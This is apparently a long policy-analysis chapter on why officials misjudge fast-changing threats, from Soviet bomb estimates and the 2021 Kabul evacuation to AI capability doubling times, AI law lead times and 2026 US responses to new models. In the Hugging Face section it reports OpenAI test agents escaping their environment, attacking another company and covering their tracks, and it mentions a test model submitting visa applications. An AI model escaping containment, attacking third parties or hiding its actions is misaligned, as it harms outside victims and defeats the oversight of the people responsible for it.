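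The assumption had some basis. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and American companies had released nearly all the leading models. But there was also public evidence against it. During 2024 DeepSeek and the Chinese company Alibaba had published some of the best models that anyone could download, and in November DeepSeek had previewed R1. A specialist who followed these releases had much less reason to be shocked. Langan Riekhof and Lin are describing policymakers, and they note that decision-makers can be surprised even after a warning.

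They also judge whether a surprise is strategic partly by the size of the response, and concede that this makes the label somewhat a matter of judgment. Some of the shock came from a figure that many people misread. DeepSeek had reported spending about $5.6 million on the final training run of the earlier model it built R1 on. Headlines compared this with the entire budgets of American laboratories, although DeepSeek had said that the figure left out its earlier research and experiments.

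R1 was strong evidence that Chinese developers could come within months of the American frontier. It was weaker evidence about whether they could compete "at scale", because training one excellent model takes far fewer chips than serving it to hundreds of millions of users or training many such models at once, and the export restrictions were aimed at the supply of chips. An official who had believed that China could not compete should have abandoned that belief in January 2025, but had little reason to conclude that China had caught up or that the restrictions had failed.

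In September 2025 the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. The centre found that they performed worse, cost more and were less secure than the American models it had chosen for comparison, and that they were much easier to trick into following harmful instructions. The department has an interest in promoting American AI, and it presented the results as proof of an American lead. But anyone could download the DeepSeek models and repeat many of the tests, so the centre could not slant its findings as easily as it could have if it were assessing a secret weapon.

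The evaluation and the shock are compatible, since a country can be behind but close. An estimate of the gap in months is more useful to officials than the claim that "China cannot compete", because they can adjust it slightly with each new model instead of having to keep or abandon it entirely. In the British AI Security Institute's cyber tests, open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, which gives a rough indication of the gap. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, but the institute was comparing open and closed models rather than countries, and only on one kind of task.

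Measuring a lag in months can also make a gap in ability look smaller than it is. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months, the models of a developer six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long. Whether that matters depends on the use. A model that far behind may be good enough to find flaws in a water utility's old software.

### Who could have reopened the question

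| Estimate | Assumption behind it | Evidence against it | Who could have reopened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb, 1946–49 | Prewar surveys showed how much uranium the Soviets could obtain | Calcium shipments, larger uranium stocks, a plutonium plant | The CIA's director and the agencies on the joint committee |
| Soviet missiles, to 1961 | The Soviets would build as many as they could | Satellite photographs | Analysts, who did so within months |
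| Iraq, 2002–03 | Saddam had kept the weapons he once had | Dissents on the nuclear evidence, empty searches | The intelligence agencies and the White House, until the invasion |
| Chinese AI, to January 2025 | China could not produce competitive AI at scale | Strong Chinese models during 2024 | Anyone who tested them and had an official's attention |

The people with reason to question an estimate seldom had the authority to change it. Every agency that could have demanded a new estimate of the Soviet bomb had already approved the old one. Lowenhaupt's colleagues understood the significance of the calcium, but they did not control the estimate. On Iraq, the State Department's dissenters could record their doubts but could not make anyone resolve them before the war. ElBaradei had the best evidence on the nuclear question, but he worked for an organisation that many in Washington distrusted.

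Hillenkoetter probably had the best opportunity of anyone in the table to correct the estimate. He received the calcium evidence, the revised uranium figures and the committee's reports, but the memorandum he signed to Truman raised the stockpile forecast and left the date unchanged. Asking his analysts what date they would give if the geological surveys were wrong would have taken him an afternoon. Some agencies now routinely ask that kind of question when they review key assumptions.

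Evidence about AI is unusually easy to get as long as developers publish their models. An American official who doubts an estimate of Chinese ability can have a new model tested within days, and the result is more like the direct evidence of a satellite photograph than the indirect evidence of a calcium shipment. If Chinese companies or the Chinese government stopped publishing their best models, analysts would have to infer what the models could do from chip imports, electricity use and the movements of engineers. Their estimates would again depend on what they assumed about a supply they could not see.

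## When estimates change faster than plans

In 2021, American intelligence twice in five months shortened its estimate of how long the Afghan government would last. But when the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August, the evacuation plans still depended largely on the older estimates.

### Two years, six months, ninety days

In February 2020 the Trump administration agreed with the Taliban to withdraw American troops by May 2021. In March 2021 intelligence agencies told President Biden that the Taliban could retake most of the country within two or three years if the troops left before the Taliban and the Afghan government had agreed to share power, according to DW's *US spies warn Biden over Afghanistan pullout* (2021). In June the agencies cut this estimate to as little as six months after the withdrawal, as The New Arab's *Afghan government may collapse 'in six months' if US troops withdraw*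 reports. On 11 August an American official told Reuters that the Taliban could isolate Kabul in 30 days and take it in 90 (Daily Sabah's *Taliban may close circle on Kabul in 30 days, capture in 90*).

Biden had announced on 14 April that the last troops would leave by 11 September. The table counts the first two estimates from that deadline, and the third from the day the official gave it:

| | Estimate | Implied date | American plan |
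|---|---|---|---|
| March | Two to three years after withdrawal | Autumn 2023 to autumn 2024 | From April: troops out by September, embassy stays open |
| June | As little as six months after withdrawal | March 2022 | Embassy stays open, with the usual summer change of staff |
| 11 August | 90 days | 9 November 2021 | Embassy starts moving staff to the airport the next day |
| 15 August | Kabul falls | | Biden orders the evacuation |

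The three estimates are not quite comparable, since the one in March concerned most of the country and the one in August concerned the capital. All of them described what "could" happen, without a probability, and the official who gave the last one added that it was "not a foregone conclusion". But each new estimate moved the date earlier, and the last date was still almost three months too late, as one would expect if analysts were giving new evidence too little weight.

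Predictions that the Afghan government would last at least a year also shared the assumption that its army would fight, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Reports warned of Afghan defeat*. The CIA had doubted this for years, while the Pentagon's intelligence agencies were more hopeful. In August the Taliban captured nine provincial capitals in six days. Each surrender gave neighbouring garrisons more reason to surrender too, so forecasts based on the previous month's pace were soon out of date.

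Other governments were no better informed. On 13 August German intelligence told a crisis meeting in Berlin that an immediate takeover of Kabul was "rather unlikely", because the Taliban had no interest in seizing it before the Americans had gone (DW's *German spies saw Kabul fall as 'rather unlikely'* (2021)). It may have been right about the Taliban, who apparently expected to wait longer, but the Afghan government collapsed completely once President Ghani fled.

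### What the embassy went on assuming

According to the State Department's *After Action Review on Afghanistan* (2022), officials for most of the period followed guidance to keep the embassy running after the troops left. They assumed in their plans that security in Kabul would not get much worse for at least several months. The Council on Foreign Relations had questioned in April whether the embassy could stay open, and the department's own security bureau also warned about the level of risk.

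In late April the department ordered some staff to leave, but the embassy did not shrink noticeably, partly because it had to take over tasks from the departing military. In late July and early August it went ahead with its normal rotation of staff, most of whom served one year. The heads of security and of the consular section had therefore been in Kabul for only weeks or days when the city fell. According to the review, this turnover was perhaps the best sign that officials lacked urgency.

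The evacuation plans largely assumed that nobody would obstruct the operation, and they left open which Afghans would be flown out and where they would go. The military began planning an evacuation in mid-May, but the State Department and the National Security Council began in earnest only about a week before Kabul fell, according to House Republicans in *US Military Warnings of Dire Situation in Afghanistan During Withdrawal Ignored* (2024). According to the State Department's review, detailed planning had been going on for months. The review also found that it was unclear who in the department was in charge of its part, which helps reconcile the two accounts. A COVID outbreak at the embassy in June slowed the work further.

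Carol Perez, the department's acting head of management at the time, told the House inquiry that "nobody ever talked about" what would happen when the Taliban came over the wall (TRT World's *US Republicans report blames Biden admin for catastrophic Afghanistan exit*). The Republicans' report also claims that the ambassador ignored triggers the Defense Department had set for an evacuation (quoted in The Post Millennial's *Biden-Harris admin prioritized optics of Afghanistan withdrawal*). If so, the government had agreed in advance on what should trigger an evacuation, but the ambassador, who had to act on that agreement, did not accept it.

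### The cable of 13 July

In the best-known warning, about two dozen embassy diplomats sent Secretary of State Antony Blinken a cable on 13 July through the dissent channel, a confidential route for staff who disagree with policy. They warned of a possible Taliban takeover and urged an airlift (NBC Bay Area, *Diplomats Urged State Dept. to Begin Evacuations From Afghanistan Last Month*, 2021). They wanted the department to start collecting information from Afghans who qualified for special visas and to begin flights by 1 August (Colorado Politics, *US diplomats sent memo urging swift evacuation of Afghan allies*, 2021).

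A task force did fly out 1,962 visa applicants and relatives in late July and early August, but the airlift that followed the fall of Kabul carried roughly 125,000 people, about 64 times as many. If the task force's flights took two weeks, moving everyone at that pace would have taken two and a half years, though the task force would no doubt have sped up with practice. The March 2021 estimate left enough time for an orderly evacuation on that scale, but no later estimate did.

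Jonathan Finer, the deputy national security adviser, answered that "nobody had this exactly right" in predicting a collapse within days (Dawn's *US diplomats sent cable in mid-July warning of potential swift Taliban takeover*). This is true of every estimate in the table, and it is a fair defence of the analysts. It is a weaker defence of the planners, who did not need an exact date. By the cost–loss rule, even a 10% chance that Kabul would fall in August justified any precaution that cost less than a tenth of the harm it would avert. Keeping experienced consular officers for another two months surely met that condition.

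### Would an early evacuation have caused the collapse?

Officials had a better reason for holding back. They feared that if Americans and their Afghan allies left visibly, Afghans would conclude that the United States had given up on the government, which would then fall. Ghani protested when the Americans sped up the departure of visa applicants. The State Department's review calls these concerns "not illegitimate" but concludes that they hindered preparations for the worst.

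How much weight the fear deserved depended on how likely a collapse was anyway. Call the harm of the collapse itself V, and the extra harm if it caught the embassy unprepared U. Suppose that in May there was a 10% chance of collapse by the autumn, and that a visible evacuation would have raised it to 40%. Leaving the cost of flights aside:

expected harm if officials wait = 0.1 × V + 0.1 × U

expected harm if they evacuate = 0.4 × V

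Evacuating is better only if U is more than three times V. Suppose that by early August the chance of collapse was 90% without an evacuation and 95% with one. Evacuating is then better if U is more than about one-eighteenth of V. So the same argument could be a good reason to wait in May but a poor one in August. Officials who revised their estimate of the danger also needed to revise the weight they gave this argument, and there is little sign that they did.

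The argument also applies only to steps that people in Kabul would notice. Listing eligible Afghans or naming one official to lead the planning need not have alarmed anyone unless it leaked. The review recommends making such planning routine at every embassy, so that a leak would reveal nothing.

### What the inquiries disagree about

House Republicans published their findings on the Afghanistan withdrawal in September 2024, two months before a presidential election. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *HFAC Afghanistan Report Executive Summary* (2024) says that Biden ignored most of his senior security advisers, who opposed withdrawing all the troops. It adds that in March 2021 John Sopko, the inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, warned that the Afghan government "probably would face collapse" after a complete withdrawal.

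That is a different charge from failing to plan. A president can believe such a forecast and still decide that staying would be worse. The Deccan Herald's *US spy agencies warn Biden of possible Taliban takeover of Afghanistan* reports that some officials cited the two-to-three-year estimate as a reason to prolong the mission. Officials who wanted to leave may have discounted it for that reason. But once Biden had decided to withdraw, expecting a collapse was a reason to prepare the evacuation sooner.

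Democrats accused the Republicans of picking testimony to suit their story and leaving out Trump's part. The State Department's review is more even-handed, criticising both administrations for giving too little thought to worst cases. But the reviewers worked for the department they were judging, and the department released only 24 of the review's 85 pages, as JURIST's *US State Department releases report on US withdrawal from Afghanistan* (2023) notes. The public pages do not mention the July cable.

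A fuller account may come from the Afghanistan War Commission (2026), which Congress set up to study the whole war. By the end of July 2026 it had conducted 381 interviews, and that year the White House gave it documents on the Biden administration's deliberations during the withdrawal. It expects to report in August 2027, six years after Kabul fell. The Pentagon has also been conducting its own review.

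### How far a capability moves while a measure is on its way

The Afghan estimates changed because events on the ground sped up. With AI, rapid change is the normal condition, and an official can do a rough calculation before deciding anything. If a capability doubles at a steady rate, then by the time a measure takes effect it will have grown by a factor of:

2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

If capability doubles every four months, it will be about 23 times today's level by the time an 18-month measure is in place. If it doubles every seven months, it will be about 6 times today's level.

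Both rates come from a measurement by the testing organisation METR. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months for the horizon at 80% success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months.

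| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 18 months | Time until growth is eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17 times | 71 times | 9 months |
| 4 months | 8 times | 23 times | 12 months |
| 7 months | 3 times | 6 times | 21 months |

For the deputy minister, the last column matters most. Suppose that shutting off a town's water requires a model to carry through a task eight times as long as today's models can manage, and that fitting the valves takes 18 months. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every seven months, the valves will be ready three months before a model can do this, but if it doubles every four months, they will be six months late. If she waits half a year for better evidence, they will be late in both cases.

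A comparison over a longer period gives some support to the middle row. METR's horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos that METR evaluated three years later. That is at least 274 times as long, or a doubling every four and a half months.

The qualifier "at least" matters because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, as its tests contain too few tasks of that length. Multiplying 16 hours by 23 gives about nine working weeks, and the existing tests cannot measure whether a model can do nine weeks' work. In March 2026, METR published a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The correction changes the doubling time only a little, but the 89-day figure still depends on a few models at the end of the series.

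Even a perfect measurement would cover only part of what an official wants to know. METR mostly tests software tasks that a computer can score, and real work is often messier. A model that succeeds half the time is of limited use to an attacker who gets one attempt, and the Mythos preview's horizon at 80% success was only about three hours. A 23-fold increase in the horizon also does not mean a proportional increase in danger, which may hardly change for years and then rise sharply once a model can complete every step of an attack.

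### Guessing at growth

Officials who skip the arithmetic will probably guess too low. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people series of numbers that grew by a constant factor and asked them to extend the series by intuition. One series might run 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 and reach about 22,000 five steps later. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to answer below a tenth of the correct value. They did worse when growth was faster, and graphs helped no more than tables.

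People make the same error when they have money at stake. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found that American households that underestimated compound interest by more tended to borrow more and save less. This is a correlation, so other differences between the households may explain part of it.

An official could make this mistake with AI. She hears that the best models could do four-hour tasks eight months ago, eight-hour tasks four months ago and 16-hour tasks today. If she expects another eight hours every four months, she will predict 52-hour tasks in 18 months. If task length instead keeps doubling every four months, the figure will be about 360 hours, roughly seven times as long.

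In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria found that participants' answers did not improve with an explanation of exponential growth or with everyday experience of such growth. Later results are more encouraging. *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (2020) reports three studies that Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran in late March 2020, as COVID-19 spread through the United States. Americans tended to see the growth in cases as a straight line. Instructions to avoid this error raised their estimates of the growth, which in turn increased their support for social distancing. The instructions may have worked better than in 1975 because these participants were thinking about a danger in the daily news. The studies measured opinions right after the instructions, so they do not show whether the effect lasted.

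Changing how exponential growth is presented may work better than teaching people about it. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases*, described the same epidemic to people in different ways and asked them to judge the benefit of measures that slowed it. People underestimated the benefit less when they saw doubling times instead of percentage growth rates. When they were asked how much time a measure would gain, instead of how many cases it would avoid, the median answer was correct. An institute could likewise write that an AI safeguard "will hold for about 12 months" instead of stating how much capability growth it can withstand.

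These experiments don't show that an official who expects AI to slow down is making a mistake. The participants in 1975 worked with series that grew exponentially by design, but real growth often stops, as when an epidemic runs out of people to infect. An official who expects a shortage of money, chips or electricity to slow AI may have good reasons, but she should be able to say what they are.

### How long AI laws take

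Legislators have chosen very different lead times for AI:

| Measure | Became law | Takes effect | Lead time | Growth at 4 months | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 months | 8 times | 3 times |
| EU high-risk duties, original date | August 2024 | August 2026 | 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |
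| The same duties, as postponed | August 2024 | December 2027 | 40 months | about 1,000 times | about 50 times |
| EU duties for AI built into products, as postponed | August 2024 | August 2028 | 48 months | about 4,000 times | about 120 times |

The New York and California laws require the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Illinois has set its audits for 2028. The European dates come from an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the first duties for high-risk systems were due to apply, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

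These lead times leave out the work before a law passes. New York's legislature approved the RAISE Act in June 2025, six months before the governor signed it and about 18 months before its start date. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. California's three months look fast partly because much of the argument had already taken place over a stricter bill, which the governor had vetoed a year earlier. Executive measures, such as the American export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, can take effect much sooner.

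The large factors in the European rows overstate the problem. The high-risk duties cover uses such as screening job applicants, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit. A hiring tool's bias does not grow in proportion to how long the best models can work without help. For those duties, a 16-month delay mainly means that more people will deal with such tools before anyone has to check them. The calculation matters more for the New York and California laws, which address what the most capable models can do. The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

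### The case for slow rules

The Commission had a respectable reason for the postponement. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. Without them, companies would have had to guess, and the rule could have produced a lot of paperwork and little safety.

Another, older argument for patience comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge observed that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but that is also when people know least about its effects. For example, the Commission's April 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act had almost nothing on general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the draft was still under negotiation, and lawmakers added a chapter on these models. If the EU had adopted the draft within a year, the law would have largely missed the most important AI systems.

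But this is an argument for taking time before a vote. Once a law has passed, its text stays the same while the technology changes, so the longer the wait before it applies, the more likely its rules are to be out of date. The extra time helps only if somebody uses it, for example to finish the standards or correct the law.

Some parts of a law also become outdated faster than others. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. DeepSeek's published figures imply that training the model underlying R1 took about a third of that, yet R1 roughly matched one of OpenAI's best models. Lawmakers had allowed for this kind of problem by letting the Commission change the threshold, or designate a model below it as a systemic risk, without a new law. The Commission cannot build up a staff of experienced inspectors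 as quickly, so it makes sense to hire and train them well before anyone is sure which models they will need to inspect.

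## Demonstrations, politics and the American response to new AI models

Most AI laws take months or years to come into force, but an alarmed government can act within days. A common view is that officials respond to demonstrations of what an AI system can do, not to forecasts. Events in the United States in 2026 allow a rough test of this view, because the same administration faced forecasts, a new model and an attack, one after another.

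### Forecasts without a shock

By March 2026 METR had published its 89-day doubling time, and Britain's AI Security Institute had published fast doubling times for AI's cyber abilities. On 20 March the White House nonetheless asked Congress for very few rules. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* (2026) describes the White House's legislative framework as an attempt to leave American companies largely unrestricted so that they could outpace Chinese rivals. The non-binding framework prioritised matters such as child safety, free speech and the workforce, and warned against vague standards, open-ended liability and fragmented state rules, according to *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026).

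The framework also recommended that suitable agencies have the technical capacity to understand the most advanced models and what they mean for national security. It therefore addressed dangerous models, but it called for existing agencies to study them and proposed no new regulator.

This is only weak evidence that forecasts fail to influence officials. Nobody outside the White House knows whether the people who wrote the framework had read the forecasts. The framework followed from a December 2025 executive order that had already called for a uniform federal policy, according to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* (2026). The administration had therefore chosen its direction before METR published its figure.

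### The response to Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is extraordinarily good at finding flaws in software. The company gave access only to selected firms, such as Apple, Google and the security company CrowdStrike. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called finance leaders together to discuss the danger to banks. The government had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", but officials took a much friendlier tone after meeting its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April. GZERO Media notes that the officials may have wanted access to the model.

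Vice President JD Vance held a call in April with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Google and Microsoft. Gokmen (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that a White House briefing had heightened Vance's concerns and that he was "alarmed". He told the executives that local governments were unprepared for the cyberattacks such models could enable. At least that month, officials acted in line with their stated beliefs. They asked Anthropic to pause its plans to give Mythos to more operators of critical digital infrastructure, and the White House put Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, in charge of the response.

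Vance is the best single example supporting the view that officials need a demonstration. He had mentioned the AI 2027 scenario the year before, so he already knew of forecasts of very fast progress, but as far as is publicly known, they had not prompted a comparable response.

However, few officials had seen Mythos do anything. Even the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the country's leading cyber agency, did not have access to it. Most officials relied on briefings and on Anthropic's own account, so they were receiving a warning from an interested source as much as a demonstration. The warning differed from a forecast mainly because the product was finished, the potential victims, such as banks, were identifiable, and there was something officials could do that week.

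A sudden response to a new model can be rational. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if a model like Mythos is more likely than not to exist by the spring. In January, one official puts the chance at 20%, and another, who trusts the published trends, puts it at 80%. The second official should act in January, while the first should wait until April, when the announcement raises her estimate to nearly 100%. If she made a mistake, it was giving the forecasts too little weight in January.

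Waiting for a demonstration works only if the precaution can be put in place quickly. The deputy minister might order valves only after a closed model can shut off a town's water. If the valves take 18 months to fit and open models still trail closed ones by four to seven months, they will be ready 11 to 14 months after an open model can do the same. Fixing a known flaw in a bank's software may take only weeks, so that fix can wait for a demonstration.

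People also learn little about the next model from a demonstration unless someone extrapolates from it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told GZERO Media that Anthropic would have a model twice as powerful in four months and eight times as powerful in a year. Forecasters were already describing this four-month doubling, and officials needed that forecast as much after Mythos as before.

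### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

By May the White House had drafted an executive order under which developers would let federal agencies test their most capable models before release. An earlier version had made the testing compulsory, according to Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order*, but it was voluntary in the final draft. Developers would have handed over a model 14 to 90 days before its public release so that agencies could look for dangers to banks, utilities and other critical services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026).

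President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already on their way to Washington. He said the United States was leading China, that he did not want to get in the way of that lead, and that the order "could have been a blocker".

The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* relays reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks telephoned Trump to argue that the reviews would slow AI down. Sacks, who left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, first indicated that he could accept the draft, but then worried that a voluntary system would become compulsory in practice and that future administrations would abuse it. According to enikos.gr's *Τι μπλόκαρε το αναμενόμενο διάταγμα Τραμπ για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Musk disputed his part, writing that he spoke to Trump only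 after the decision and did not know what the order contained. The accounts agree that Sacks intervened at the last moment.

OpenAI's chief lobbyist broadly supported the order, while other companies wanted to cut its longest review from 90 days to 14.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, without a public ceremony. It gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, and it adds the commerce secretary to the officials who must be consulted (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The National Security Agency runs secret tests under the order (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). The order also disclaims any power to require a licence or advance approval for a model (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, 2026).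 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it (Fortune, 2026).

The objections therefore delayed the order by 12 days and cut the longest review by 60 days. New evidence about Mythos does not explain the cancellation on 21 May, since the model's capabilities had not changed. But Trump did sign an order within eight weeks of the Mythos announcement. Seventeen months earlier he had revoked President Biden's order, which used a defence production law to make developers share safety test results.

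The order's largest gap is that its review does not cover open models, according to Sanger and Volz in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. The government can examine a dangerous ability when it first appears in a closed American model, but not when a company in China or elsewhere later puts a similar model online for anyone to download.

That same month, the administration imposed compulsory export controls on Anthropic's most capable models. It was apparently more willing to restrict who could use an American model abroad than to restrict its release at home.

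### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which are models that take actions on a computer by themselves, could carry out cyberattacks. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Investigators later found that nearly 700 agents had joined the attack and tried to cover their tracks, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. The agents were pursuing a goal that people had set for the test, but nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, and the company did not trace it to its agents until 20 July.

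If officials respond to demonstrations, the Hugging Face incident should have moved them more than Mythos had, because it had already caused harm, whereas Mythos was a company's account of what a model could do. Yet in mid-September Sanger and Volz found that Washington had produced "almost no substantive response" to the summer's events. They also report that until September many members of Congress paid attention to AI only because their voters disliked data centres.

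The two cases called for different remedies. Mythos raised the danger that criminals or foreign governments would use AI to attack American banks, and the United States already has agencies that defend banks against hackers. No criminal was directing the agents at Hugging Face. To prevent a repeat, the government would have to supervise how American companies test their own systems, and no agency had that job.

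The June order did little about this, because its review begins at most 30 days before a release, and a company may run agents internally for months before that. An official who thought in June that the AI problem had been dealt with would have overlooked this period of internal use.

The facts also came out slowly. Investigators did not publish the number of agents until late August, six weeks after the attack. Other breakouts became public weeks or months late, some only because independent researchers found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. These delays were an ordinary failure at the first of the four steps, because officials cannot respond to a demonstration they have not heard about.

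### From "hoax" to accord

Warnings multiplied in late summer. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reports that more than 100 signatories of an open letter told hospitals and companies they had a "limited window" to prepare for AI cyberattacks. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the industry to slow down and the government to step in. An Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned in public protest. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads research on keeping AI in line with human goals, put the risk of mass extinction within ten years above 10%. On 12 September Amodei called for a global slowdown, and Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him.

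These were forecasts rather than demonstrations, and Trump rejected them. Sacks called Coxon's warnings a coordinated media operation "designed to scare the public". Jensen Huang of Nvidia blamed the cybersecurity industry for stirring up fear. Nvidia and the cybersecurity industry both have a stake in the matter, so Huang's reassurance deserves as much skepticism as the industry's warnings.

The table sets what officials said that autumn beside what they did:

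| | What they said | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September | Trump: he has no concerns about AI causing human extinction | Nothing new |
| Mid-September | Trump: fears of an AI takeover are "all a hoax", but "we have to be careful" | Nothing new |
| 29 September | Trump: the accord with AI companies is "morally binding" | Signed the accord, which is voluntary |
| 15 October | Task force leaders: late reporting of incidents "will not be tolerated" | Commissioned a report on AI risk and discussed no new rules |
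| 12 November | Task force: work on standards for reporting incidents is making progress | Discussed how to encourage reports, without making them compulsory |
| 3 December | White House: recent AI discoveries in cryptography are no "immediate and widespread threat" | Agreed dates with the companies for audits and internal controls |

Two weeks after the "hoax" remarks, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the accord. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls on what their models can do, teams to run those controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the work. Zuckerberg reportedly proposed the accord to Trump at a state dinner for Chinese leader Xi Jinping and then drafted it (Stan, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did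 not sign.

Trump probably hadn't changed his mind about the danger in two weeks. Companies had written the accord for themselves and it required little of him, so he could sign it without believing the warnings. In most failures after the second step, officials accept a warning and do nothing about it. Trump instead rejected the warning in public, then took a small action that it would have justified.

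### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026). On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by his intelligence director, Jay Clayton. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that its members include Vance and Bessent. Both had reacted quickly to Mythos in April.

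The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle AI, which ends on 12 February 2027. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the president's science advisers are to write a report on cybersecurity, biological dangers and "model control and accountability". The last subject is close to the fear that Trump had called a hoax a month earlier. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

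Emil Michael, a senior defence official and a vice chair of the task force, is building a system through which developers would warn the government of break-ins and other incidents. It addresses the slow disclosure that followed the Hugging Face incident. The threat to tolerate no delay is hard to enforce, however, because no federal rule requires the companies to report. In November the task force also looked for ways to let banks and power companies report attacks without fear of being sued or prosecuted. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share such information was due to expire in December.

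The Justice Department has its own superintelligence task force. Its job is mainly to coordinate prosecutions of people who misuse AI and to protect American technology from foreign theft, but also to advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). In November Clayton also temporarily took over as national cyber director. Having one person run intelligence, AI policy and cyber policy could speed up decisions, but it leaves fewer senior officials who can disagree with him.

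On 3 December officials and the six companies set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

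Published dates are an improvement because anyone can check in January whether the auditors exist. But even if the companies keep to the timetable, the first auditors will arrive almost nine months after the Mythos announcement. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months, it will have grown about 4.6 times in that period. The dates are also only promises, so a company that misses one will not have broken the law.

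### The case for restraint

The administration's case against slowing AI development is better than the word "hoax" suggests. Its main argument is that if the United States slows down, China will take its place. When asked about extinction, Trump said he was concerned about the "very bad position" the country would be in if it did not win. A lead may also help safety because, as McGuire points out, the United States can risk holding back a dangerous model only while China is months away from building its own. GZERO Media cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese language models were about seven months behind.

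The administration also argues that AI brings investment and jobs. Trump called data centres "the oil of the next 20, 25 years" and said that they make states wealthy. Vague rules and open-ended liability could put these gains at risk because companies would not know how to comply, and different rules in every state would make compliance even harder. Sacks also fears that once an agency can examine a model before release, a later president could use that power to punish a company or control what its model says.

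Officials can also argue that they already have what they need. Breaking into computers is a crime with or without AI, and the June order directed the attorney general to prioritize such cases, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Companies can behave responsibly without a law, as Anthropic did when it held back Mythos. The gravest warnings are also uncertain, and many computer scientists think they are exaggerated, whereas slowing a major industry would certainly be costly.

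The China argument is much stronger against a pause in development than against a review before release. A 30-day review would take up about a seventh of a seven-month lead, and a 90-day review more than 40% of it. Even these figures overstate the loss, because a company can go on training its next model while the government examines the last one. The company would lose some weeks of sales, but not necessarily any of its technical lead.

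Sacks's fear is reasonable, but cancelling an order does little to prevent what he describes. Any later president can sign an order that makes reviews compulsory, just as Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. A law that required reviews and limited how the government could use them would give companies more lasting protection.

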